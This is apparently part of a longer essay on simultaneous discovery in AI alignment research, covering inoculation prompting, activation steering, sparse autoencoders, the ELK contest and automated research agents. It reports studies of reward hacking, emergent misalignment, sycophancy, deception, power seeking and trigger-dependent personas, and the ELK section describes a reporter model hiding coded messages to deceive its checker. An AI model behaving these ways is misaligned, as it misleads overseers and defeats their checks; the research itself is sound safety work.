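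Tan and colleagues mostly wanted to choose which of two traits a model learns. When they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, it answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When they put a request for Spanish in front of the Spanish half only, the model learned to answer in French. They also tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. One contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost completely prevented the general misbehaviour in all three.

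In their most direct test of the explanation, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and that one called Alice writes in capitals. Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with either "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" in front. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, although only the earlier training linked Bob to Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, which they could not explain.

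The groups disagreed on one point. Tan's group found that a request works poorly if it describes only half the data. Wichers's group put a request for cheating in front of a mix of solutions, half honest and half cheating, and the method worked well. The groups discussed this conflict under their joint announcement but didn't resolve it.

Azarbal and colleagues worked on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own training examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes their method, which they called recontextualization. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. Any cheating that remains in the answers therefore looks like something the user allowed. According to Anthropic's summary, this can reduce reward hacking.

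### How separate the groups were

The two October groups seem to have started from different theories. Tan's group started from the problem of selective learning. A member of Wichers's team wrote under the announcement that their project began with the idea of keeping the model obedient, since a model that cheats when told to cheat is still following instructions. By then, the researcher doubted that this was why the method worked.

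But they also had a common source that came close to containing the method. The first paper on emergent misalignment, from February 2025, included a control experiment with requests for insecure code for teaching purposes. Two members of Tan's group, Tan and Niels Warncke, had co-written that paper.

Later evidence suggests that the control is the same idea as inoculation prompting, not just a similar one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data. The models behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a remark about preparing materials for a class. Models trained with inoculation prompts have the same weakness. The control would still not count as a discovery on Patinkin's test, because it was used to find out what causes misalignment and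 was not offered as a remedy.

The groups also had personal links. Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks, a senior member of Wichers's team, for feedback and discussions, but don't say when these happened. Wichers's team took its arithmetic task from an earlier study by Azarbal, which Tan's group also cites. Henry Sleight, who advised Wichers's team, had co-written a July 2025 paper on preventative steering. This technique pushes a model towards a bad trait during training by altering its internal activity, and the joint announcement describes it as a variant of inoculation prompting.

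Several of these people took part in the same few training programmes. Wichers and the second author, Aram Ebtekar, were Anthropic Fellows, and five of their co-authors, including Azarbal, belonged to ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a mentoring programme for people entering the field. Azarbal had done the earlier study in a third programme, SPAR. In 2026 David Africa, a member of Tan's group, supervised SPAR fellows who worked on inoculation prompting (Gautam and Shah, 2026, *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*).

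Azarbal and Wichers each co-wrote the other's paper, so Azarbal's version is not a third discovery. The other two groups made a real simultaneous discovery, since nothing suggests that either took the method from the other. But this is weak evidence that anyone who met the problem would have thought of this solution.

Somewhat better evidence comes from robotics. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI published hindsight experience replay, which helps a robot learn from its failures. When the robot pushes a block to the wrong place, the method relabels the training record as if that place had been the target. Inoculation prompting also changes the instruction to match what happened, but the inoculation groups wanted to limit what the model learned, whereas the robot's trainers wanted it to learn from the relabelled example. Wichers and colleagues cite the 2017 paper among related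 work, so it may have been another source.

### Doubts about the explanation

Another possible reason that a request always present in training and never in use reduces a behaviour is that the model may learn to behave that way only when it sees the request. Any fixed sentence might then work, and the model might also lose the good habits it learned in training when that sentence is absent.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven set-ups and attributed part of the effect to this. Both had been in Tan's original group. Tan also co-wrote Dubiński's paper, which contains a striking example. Without inoculation, models trained on innocent-looking facts from Hitler's biography said their name was Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a certain format was present. The researchers added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character"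 to the training prompts. In seven of ten training runs, the rate without a system prompt fell to 1 per cent or less, but putting the sentence back raised it to nearly 100 per cent. Instructing the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought Hitler back at a substantial rate.

Dependence on the training context cannot fully explain why inoculation prompting works, because irrelevant sentences in the prompt usually do little. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on malicious answers and scored its malice from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 without any defence and 31.6 with inoculation prompts, while neutral sentences left 95 per cent of the malice. Most of the malice that remained after inoculation disappeared when the researchers changed the system prompt, so the behaviour did depend partly on the training context. *Inoculation Prompting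 Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that inoculation worked better than placebo prompts. Inoculation prompts with strong requests cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent.

Other work has narrowed the claims. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely correct a user's false claim, and correcting it matters more than not praising it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* attributes the return of a suppressed trait to prompts that put the model in an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt produced, even if the wording differs. Tan and colleagues changed their title for the 2026 conference version, replacing the claim that eliciting a trait in training "can suppress" it at test time with the claim that doing so "can reduce" its expression.

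Developers still use the method. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic applied it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and kept it as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inoculation Adapters* that it cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments. Their own variant replaces the request with a small add-on to the model's weights that already has the bad trait, and they remove the add-on after training.

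Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduce leaks by leaving the request off a small set of clean examples, as little as 1 per cent of the data, and repeating those examples more often. Africa and Holmes replace the English request with a new token that users cannot type. On one model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English request made 32 per cent of answers misaligned after Dymkiewicz's method and 0.1 per cent after the token method, although the token method failed against sycophancy and harassment. Two months before Africa and Holmes, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, also used a new token, which they gave a meaning through an extra stage of training. They found that ordinary inoculation prompting worked better. Africa co-wrote both papers on new tokens, so they are not independent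 discoveries.

### Steering a model by adding to its activations

As a language model reads text, it turns each word into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can change what it writes by adding another list, a steering vector, to these. To get one, they might run the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtract the second set of activations from the first. If *h* is the activation at some layer and *v* the difference, the model continues from

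*h* + *cv*

where *c* sets the strength of the push.

Nishant Subramani and colleagues published steering vectors for GPT-2 in May 2022. They searched for a vector for each sentence they chose, and showed that adding it made the model produce almost any such sentence. On 13 May 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues described a simpler method in a forum post, which used subtraction instead of a search. On 6 June, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard published a method that shifts selected parts of a model towards truthful answers. It raised one model's score on a test of truthfulness from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

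Turner's team cited Subramani's paper, so those two don't count as independent. There is much stronger evidence that Turner's and Li's teams worked independently. Li's work appeared 24 days after Turner's, too soon for Li's team to have run its experiments in response, and each team had built on its own earlier work. Li had altered the activations of a network that played the board game Othello in October 2022, and Turner's team had done the same to a network that solved mazes in March 2023. Both teams also knew that simple arithmetic works on a model's internal representations. Since 2013, researchers had been subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" to get roughly "queen".

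No new tool clearly explains the timing. Li used LLaMA, which Meta had released in February 2023, but Turner's team used a version of GPT-2 that had been public since 2019. The results on game-playing networks are a more likely trigger, because they showed that changing activations could change behaviour in a controlled way.

By 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had found in *AxBench* that prompting controls a finished model better than steering does. Steering has since gained a second use as a defence during training, in the preventative steering that Sleight worked on. Grant and colleagues compared this with inoculation prompting and found that the two are not interchangeable. When they trained an already malicious model on more malicious data, steering lowered its score by 61 points relative to undefended training, while inoculation lowered it by 0.7. Inoculation also makes the training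 data less surprising to the model, as the original explanation requires, while steering can make it more surprising. Preventative steering is therefore probably related to inoculation prompting but not the same discovery.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and Hebrew. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that involves many units. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small network that turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from that list. Training minimizes

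‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding and the second penalizes using many numbers at once. If all goes well, each number in *f* stands for one concept.

In March 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues broke a language model's activations into sparse parts, using an older algorithm instead of an autoencoder. Bruno Olshausen, a member of the group, had used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex responds to images. In September 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* showed superposition in tiny networks and suggested sparse coding as a way to undo it. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture reported early results with sparse autoencoders that December. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published a full demonstration on language models on 15 September 2023, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic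 published another on 4 October. Bricken's team split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences.

Cunningham's and Bricken's papers appeared 19 days apart, but they came from the same line of work. Sharkey co-wrote Cunningham's paper, and Bricken's team worked at the company that had published the suggestion. Yun's paper is stronger evidence that the idea could be found independently, because it came 18 months before *Toy Models of Superposition*. It also shows that the technique was available before most alignment researchers adopted it, which is relevant to the wider complaint that interpretability research repeats older work.

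The method's reputation has since become mixed. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that much simpler classifiers were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Three months later, OpenAI researchers used them to find a "toxic persona" feature that helps to control emergent misalignment. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for discovering unexpected concepts than for detecting known ones.

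### Language models as simulators

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, could continue a physicist's lecture or a conspiracy theorist's rant equally well, so it was hard to say what the model itself believed or wanted. *Simulators*, a forum post published in September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus, compared the model to a physics engine. On this account, the physicist and the conspiracy theorist are characters that the model simulates, and they may have goals even if the model has none.

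Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, published *Language Models as Agent Models* three months later. He argued that a model trained to predict text learns to infer the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written the text, and uses them to predict what comes next. In May 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds released a paper that described chatbots as playing roles. *Nature* published it that November.

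The role-play paper cites *Simulators* and builds on it. No link between Andreas and janus is known. Both claimed that one model can represent many different agents, but janus was more interested in what this means for alignment, and Andreas in what models can learn about people from text alone. By the autumn of 2022, social scientists were also using GPT-3 to imitate survey respondents and experimental subjects. They had noticed the same ability, but their use for it was practical and did not require a general theory of what the model was.

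People who use such a model for an hour tend to notice that it can take on almost any voice, so the agreement is good evidence that the framing is easy to come up with and much weaker evidence that it is right. The framing's later usefulness is a better test. Dubiński and colleagues explain their results with "conditional personas", which a model adopts or drops according to small cues in the prompt. The member of Wichers's team who gave up the obedience theory likewise suggested that inoculation works by keeping training from strengthening a "reward hacking persona". Both explanations borrow the idea of characters from the simulator framing, but developers now train one character, the assistant, so heavily that a finished chatbot is less like a neutral engine than GPT-3 was.

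### Ripe ideas or a close network

Several groups may reach an idea at nearly the same time because the last thing it depended on has just become available. In that case, people should reach it by different routes soon afterward, including people who don't know each other. If a close network is responsible instead, the finders should have collaborators, mentors or drafts in common.

| Method | What had recently appeared | Finders | Gaps | Links between them |
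|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Emergent misalignment paper with its educational control (February 2025) | Tan; Wichers (both October 2025) | None: released together | Common source, contacts and collaborators |
| Activation steering | Altered activations in game-playing networks (October 2022 and March 2023) | Subramani (May 2022); Turner (May 2023); Li (June 2023) | 12 months, then less than 1 | Turner cites Subramani; none known between Turner and Li |
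| Sparse autoencoders | *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), for all but Yun | Yun (March 2021); Sharkey (December 2022); Cunningham (September 2023); Bricken (October 2023) | 21 months, 9 months, then less than 1 | Sharkey worked on two of the four; Bricken's company published the suggestion |
| Simulator account | GPT-3 (May 2020) | janus (September 2022); Andreas (December 2022); Shanahan (May 2023) | 3 months, then nearly 6 | Shanahan cites janus; none known between janus and Andreas |

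Activation steering fits the first description best, and the simulator account fits it fairly well. In both cases, someone at a university with no known tie to the forum writers reached nearly the same idea within months. Inoculation prompting and the sparse autoencoders of 2023 fit the second description. The people who found them had a source that either suggested the method or reported trying something very similar, and some of them had helped write that source.

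The network also connects the cases. Alexander Turner, who proved theorems about power-seeking and led one of the steering teams, co-wrote Azarbal's paper. Owain Evans co-wrote the papers on emergent misalignment, preventative steering and conditional misalignment. By September 2026, Gillioz from Wichers's team was writing with Tan and Riché, which would make it even harder to count future discoveries by the two groups as independent.

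Researchers in a close network can still duplicate each other's work, because they may hear about it too late. The two inoculation groups learned of each other's projects only when both were well advanced. Projects in this field can take a few months, and people often don't discuss an idea widely until they have results. Many researchers can therefore get the same idea from a new paper and be nearly finished before they find out about each other.

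The groups' decision to publish together also affected how the discovery was recorded. If Tan's group had published alone in the summer, Wichers's team might have dropped its project or presented it as a follow-up, and inoculation prompting would look like the discovery of one group. Fields in which rivals coordinate their releases will appear to have more multiple discoveries than fields in which the slower team gives up.

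Merton asked whether a field would have got an idea without a particular person, and the links between the groups matter less for that question. If Tan's group had never taken up inoculation prompting, Wichers's team would very probably have published it that autumn anyway. Members of a close network can easily replace one another because they have read the same papers and talked to the same people. For the same reason, their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would have had the same idea.

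## What happens when many solvers get the same alignment problem

Nobody knows how many other researchers tried something like inoculation prompting in 2025 and gave up. In a contest, though, the organizers choose the problem and see every proposal, including the ones that fail. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran such a contest in January and February 2022 and received 197 proposals for one alignment problem, many of them very similar.

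### A contest on getting a model to report what it knows

The problem, eliciting latent knowledge, is to get a model to report information it represents internally. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a camera is pointed at a diamond, and a model called the predictor has learned to predict what the camera will show next. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but a person watching the video will think the diamond is safe.

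Contestants had to find a way to train a second model, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can check its answers only in situations they understand, where two very different reporters would score equally well. A "direct translator" answers from the information in the predictor's internal state, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, which is when an honest answer matters most.

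The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that would produce the direct translator. A proposal had to withstand every counterexample the center had described so far, but it didn't have to solve the problem completely. The announcement described "a large space of possible training strategies", of which the center had explored only a small fraction.

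The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Several proposals contained tricks or counterexamples new to the center, but most took approaches it had already considered, and about 90 per cent of the proposals fell into a few main families. The organizers wrote that they had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

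The table sorts the winning entries by family, as the center did.

| Family | Winning entries | How it favours honest answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to another AI | 16 | Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Fewer inputs | 6 | Penalize the reporter for using many parts of the predictor | Guessing what a person believes may take fewer parts than finding the truth |
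| Series of reporters | 3 | Start with a simple predictor and update the reporter in small steps | The predictor may start to represent the world in a new way, which no small step can follow |
| Compressed state | 2 | Shrink the predictor's state until it can answer questions but not show what a person would believe | The best compression may itself depend on what a person would believe |
| Continuity | 1 | Penalize answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes little | A tiny change in the state, such as adding the word "not", may stand for a big change in the world |
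| Causal intervention | 1 | Change one answer, rerun the predictor and see if the other answers stay plausible | The reporter notices the interference and invents a consistent story |

In the most popular version of the most popular idea, the second AI tries to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Learning that the diamond is gone should help it guess, but learning what a person watching a film mistakenly believes should not.

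The center's first counterexample was steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The reporter could keep giving the human simulator's answers while passing information to the second AI through its choice of words. Entrants blocked this by allowing only short answers or by requiring answers to be consistent with each other. The center then suggested that the reporter could hide its message in answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Only proposals that forced the center to resort to this second counterexample won a prize.

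### What the list of winners can and can't tell us

The list has 29 entries, some of them joint, in six families. Of the 406 pairs of entries, 139 are from the same family, so the collision probability is about 34 per cent, roughly what three equally popular families would give. Two families have only one entry each, so the Good–Turing method gives a 7 per cent chance that the next winner would bring a new family. The Chao1 estimate is eight families in total, two more than are on the list.

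The estimate of eight is clearly too low for the contest as a whole, since the center's account of the results describes nine main strategies and seven others. The estimate uses only the winners, which the judges had filtered. For example, many entrants suggested using AI assistants to help people label the training data, but that approach has no row in the table because the center had already addressed it in its report on the problem.

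Even for the winners, the Chao1 estimate depends on a few people. If one of the two compression entries had not won, the formula would divide by zero. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* also names Scott Viteri, who won $10,000 but is missing from the later list of families. Counting Viteri's proposal as a seventh family would raise the estimated total from 8 to between 11 and 12. The collision probability is less sensitive to individual people. Holden Karnofsky, who could not accept a prize because of a seat on the center's board, appears in two families, but counting Karnofsky only once changes the probability by little more than one percentage point.

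Where the center drew the boundaries between families matters more. It grouped proposals by the counterexample that defeats them, which is close to what "idea family" means here. But the largest family includes second AIs that guess the predictor's internal state, ones that predict future video, and ones that try to tamper with the camera or protect it. If that family's 16 entries were split into groups of 8, 4 and 4, the collision probability would fall to 15 per cent.

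The entrants had also all been asked to read the center's report, which explained the problem in the center's terms and worked through several strategies and their failures. The report had already discussed penalizing a reporter for relying on the wrong parts of the predictor, and the six entries in the "fewer inputs" family developed the same intuition. In the announcement, the center added that better training data probably wouldn't be enough and that it was most interested in proposals that looked inside the model. So it is hardly surprising that entrants came up with approaches the center had already considered.

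When several people submitted a similar idea, the center could publish it with a counterexample that later entrants also had to address. Without this rule, the proposals might have been even more alike.

Entrants could also read each other's suggestions. People rarely put a number on how independent their own ideas were, but someone who had won an earlier prize for a published idea did so in a comment on the forum version of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. They estimated that they would have been about half as likely to think of the idea without a previous comment by Viteri. They proposed giving Viteri a quarter of the money, reasoning that half of the idea's chance of existing depended on both people, so the two should split half the money equally.

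The organizers' surprise is still informative. They had written the report and the rules, so they knew better than anyone how much the entrants would have in common, yet they expected more variety than they got.

The most popular idea has since reappeared. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a model's activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. This looks very much like rewarding a reporter when a second AI can guess the predictor's state. Co-author Samuel Marks appears to be the Sam Marks who won the largest prize in the contest's first round, so it would be unwise to count this as an independent rediscovery. The paper also shows that people may want to build something the center had rejected, since the center was looking for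 a strategy that works in the worst case, and a method that fails there can still be useful.

### The first ideas of newcomers

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks that newcomers to alignment arrive at the same ideas even without a contest. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022), he guessed that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI. The helper might interpret another model's internals, look for problems in its plans, or design an aligned system.

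People who know less about the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they come up. People with a background in theory or older kinds of AI tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning or its cooperative version, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to work out. Wentworth started with a variant of the cooperative version, in notes from about 2016 or 2017. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had published the cooperative version in 2016, so if Wentworth hadn't read their paper, they came up with similar ideas independently at almost the same time.

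Wentworth was arguing against the proposal to fund almost everyone who wants to try alignment research, the way venture capitalists back many companies hoping one succeeds. This approach works best when the bets are unrelated. If 75 per cent of newcomers start with the same idea, two picked at random will both have it 56 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for two winners of the contest.

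The 75 per cent is a guess, and Wentworth presented the whole post as subjective and tentative. The category is also very broad, so two people who both want an AI to help with alignment may have little else in common. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that the newcomers' ideas were "entire research topics unto themselves", all reasonable to work on, and that their mistake was to offer them as solutions.

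Later events support Hubinger's reply, since AI agents now do some alignment research. If most newcomers in 2022 did suggest using AI for this, they agreed on an idea worth trying.

Wentworth wanted newcomers to move quickly past their first ideas by looking for flaws in them, and had spent the summer training about a dozen people to do so. Radford Neal pointed out that the standard reason for dismissing an idea may be wrong, and that the field may need someone who notices. A newcomer can question a dismissal more easily when reading it in a paper than when hearing it from a mentor.

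Wentworth answered that the trainees got very little feedback on their ideas and mostly criticized their own plans and each other's. But the training also included several days of practice at predicting what Wentworth or Eliezer Yudkowsky would say. Jan Kulveit replied that alignment research had probably suffered, on average, because too many people imagined Yudkowsky's objections and so came to think in a crude version of his terms. Training of this kind could replace one common idea with another.

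Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has nearly the opposite worry. In 2023 Soares argued that the space of possible approaches is extremely broad and that each talented newcomer sets off in a new direction. Soares named Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy as people whose research does little to speed up the others'. If their efforts "stacked", four times as many researchers would finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares had tried several ways to get people to combine their efforts, and none had worked.

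Wentworth and Soares could both be right. Wentworth was describing beginners' first ideas, while Soares was describing people who had worked on alignment for years and become known for their own agendas. Someone with common ideas would have been less likely to make Soares's list. Wentworth fits both accounts because he started with a common idea and ended up with an unusual one.

The benefit of trying different approaches depends on how research succeeds. In a deliberately crude model, Soares imagined that every approach works after exactly 30 years, so starting ten more saves no time. If each approach has the same chance of succeeding every year and takes 30 years on average, the first of ten independent approaches will succeed after an average of three years. Ten teams that share one flawed idea don't get this benefit, because they will all fail.

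### Nine copies of one model

Language models make it easy to give the same problem to many solvers. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, including safety and bias in language models. After they removed ideas whose text was too similar to an earlier one, only about 200 per topic remained, so each distinct idea had come up about twenty times on average.

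Human reviewers still rated the model's ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. A reviewer who sees an idea once can't tell that the model would have suggested it nineteen more times.

That model only wrote its ideas down, but newer agents also test theirs, so they can learn which ones work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only labels from a much weaker one. People may face the same difficulty if they have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

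Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents that each got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code, and after five days their best method scored 0.97. Another nine agents, with no assigned starting points, quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers had.

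To measure how varied the agents' ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families, including self-training, data filtering and a catch-all. They then calculated the Shannon entropy, which is zero bits when all the ideas belong to one family and rises by one bit each time the number of equally popular families doubles. Entropy soon collapsed in the undirected team as the agents concentrated on a few families such as self-training, but the assigned directions prevented this in the other team.

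A shortage of workable ideas can't explain the collapse. The directed agents found very different methods that all scored far above 0.23, some of them in directions the researchers had expected to fail, and the undirected agents could have tried these methods too. One method, which scored 0.93, searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that tracks truth. Another, which scored 0.75, kept the examples whose labels best matched the strong model's measure of similarity between examples.

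The shared forum may have led the agents to similar ideas, but it is probably not the whole explanation. During development, Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas before there were any results to copy. That pool also leaned heavily towards self-training. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it, so the preference seems to come at least partly from the model.

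For this reason, nine copies of Claude are more like one researcher asked nine times than nine researchers. By the formula survey statisticians use for members of one household, nine agents whose choices had a correlation of 0.9 would count as about 1.1 independent agents, though nobody has measured the real correlation. The comparison of directed and undirected agents also involved only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in their scores could be luck.

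### 1,601 methods for ten problems

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a much larger experiment. They chose ten known failures, such as deception, and set five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each. The agents had to train the failure out of a small model without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Together they proposed 1,601 methods. (Wen and Kirchner had worked on the earlier experiment too, so the two don't come from separate research groups.)

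For each failure, one approach dominated. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Two methods drawn at random would both use the leading approach about 96 per cent of the time for sycophancy and 90 per cent for power seeking.

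The agents did adapt to the problem. On jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and on concealed uncertainty, they switched partway through from ordinary fine-tuning on examples to preference optimization, once it performed better. Across all ten failures, 56 per cent of methods used fine-tuning, 28 per cent used preference optimization and 14 per cent used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Two methods drawn at random from that pool would be of the same type about 41 per cent of the time.

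Hardly any of this was independent rediscovery. Before the agents started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey with step-by-step instructions for existing methods. Each agent posted its results and code to a forum, and a leaderboard ranked every method. Chen and colleagues designed the system so that agents would extend each other's work instead of reinventing it. Five agents worked on each failure. Across all failures, the agents produced 1,601 methods, roughly 30 each, and many were revisions of a method already on the leaderboard.

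The leading approach to sycophancy builds on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. Anthropic's summary of the experiment also reports that the agents mostly converged on methods the research literature favours. The 98 per cent therefore measures how closely a team follows a good lead, not how often separate teams would have found it.

Chen and colleagues removed the survey and the forum in runs on sycophancy, but compared only the scores. Comparing how varied the ideas were could test whether these tools influenced them. With every tool available, the best of the first 150 methods closed 23.3 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The figure was 17.1 per cent without the forum, 20.7 per cent without either the survey or the internet, and 29.4 per cent with the survey but no internet. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up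 differed by more than these figures do, so they are not reliable evidence that the tools helped, let alone that they caused the convergence.

The agents may also have converged on self-distillation because it works. In another set of single runs on sycophancy, agents that could use only ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6 per cent of the gap. Agents that could also use a form of self-distillation reached 18.7 per cent, and 84 per cent of their acceptable methods used it. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4 per cent. If the agents converged on self-distillation because it works, their agreement is partly a response to evidence, and other researchers who ran the same tests might reach the same conclusion.

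#### Whether variety helped

In the April experiment, the more varied team did better. Chen and colleagues found no such pattern over the ten failures, where the variety of ideas stayed about level or fell slightly while the best score kept rising. They also found that about 80 per cent of the final score came in the first quarter of a run, when most teams were still exploring. But early gains are usually the easiest, however people search, and nobody had made some teams more varied than others in these ten runs.

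In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, seven teams of five agents started with no human idea, seven with one human idea shared by all five agents, and seven with five different human ideas, one for each agent. At first, the teams with five ideas had an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally popular families, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for the teams that shared one. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families out of a possible eight. Teams with no human idea had the highest average score, but the differences were within the margin of error.

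With seven teams of each kind, this is much firmer evidence than the single-run comparisons. It also shows that different starting points don't keep a team varied for long if everyone can see which method is working best. In April the assigned directions did keep the agents on different approaches. The instructions may partly explain the difference, since the agents in the jailbreak experiment were allowed to drop their human idea if something else clearly worked better.

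#### How the human ideas compared

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they produced 30. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures. The comparison favors the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while the people couldn't revise theirs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the study, calls the human ideas "one-shot".

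The novelty scores are more relevant here because they depend partly on whether someone else would probably have found the same method. Three Claude models searched the web for earlier work and scored each idea's novelty from 1 to 100. One of their questions was whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably come up with the method. On sycophancy, the human ideas scored 36 and the agents' winning method scored 39. On power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. By this measure, experienced people were no more original than the agents. However, the judges came from the same family of models as the agents and may share their sense of what is obvious.

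When Chen and colleagues allowed the agents to test only ideas that a judge found surprising, the winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 on sycophancy and 66 on power seeking. These methods did at least as well as the earlier winners on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. As in April, the agents had not tried some good ideas until someone pushed them to look for different ones.

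On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method had the same core. Both start with a small model that states a fact when asked normally but contradicts it under pressure, for example when a user offers a tip for a different answer. Both then train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without it. The human proposal concentrates on questions where the model changed its answer under pressure, while the AI method pairs true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model learns to correct false statements without also contradicting true ones.

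The person's and the machine's proposals both cite the same 2024 paper on training a model to answer consistently when a prompt tries to bias it, so their similarity is weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than it appears. The human proposal also cites a 2025 paper that had tried nearly the same approach against sycophancy on the model in question. The rules required the concept to be the researcher's own but allowed AI assistants to help find papers, so the person and the agent may have had the same kind of help finding them.

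## How well alignment's communities read one another

The person and the AI agent who proposed the same remedy for deception cited the same 2024 paper. Communities that read different papers may repeat each other's work without noticing, and several researchers say this has happened in alignment. The main studies of the field count things that are easier to observe than reading, such as who writes papers together and whose papers use similar words.

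### Who writes with whom

To compare AI safety with AI ethics, Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove irrelevant matches. They labelled authors by the terms in their papers, dropped everyone with only one paper, and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1 per cent join people from the same camp.

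Roytburg and Miller also found that 73.5 per cent of the co-authorship links involving a safety researcher stay within safety, and 68.2 per cent of those involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. Combined with the overall figure of about 83 per cent of links staying within one camp, these percentages imply that of every 100 links, about 47 are within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about 51 links in 100 would have stayed within one camp, rather than 83.

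The percentages are exactly consistent if every linked author counts as either safety or ethics. But Roytburg and Miller classify 51 per cent of these authors as mixed, because their papers matched terms from both lists. The calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. Either way, the field looks less divided than the headline figure suggests, because half of its regular authors use both vocabularies.

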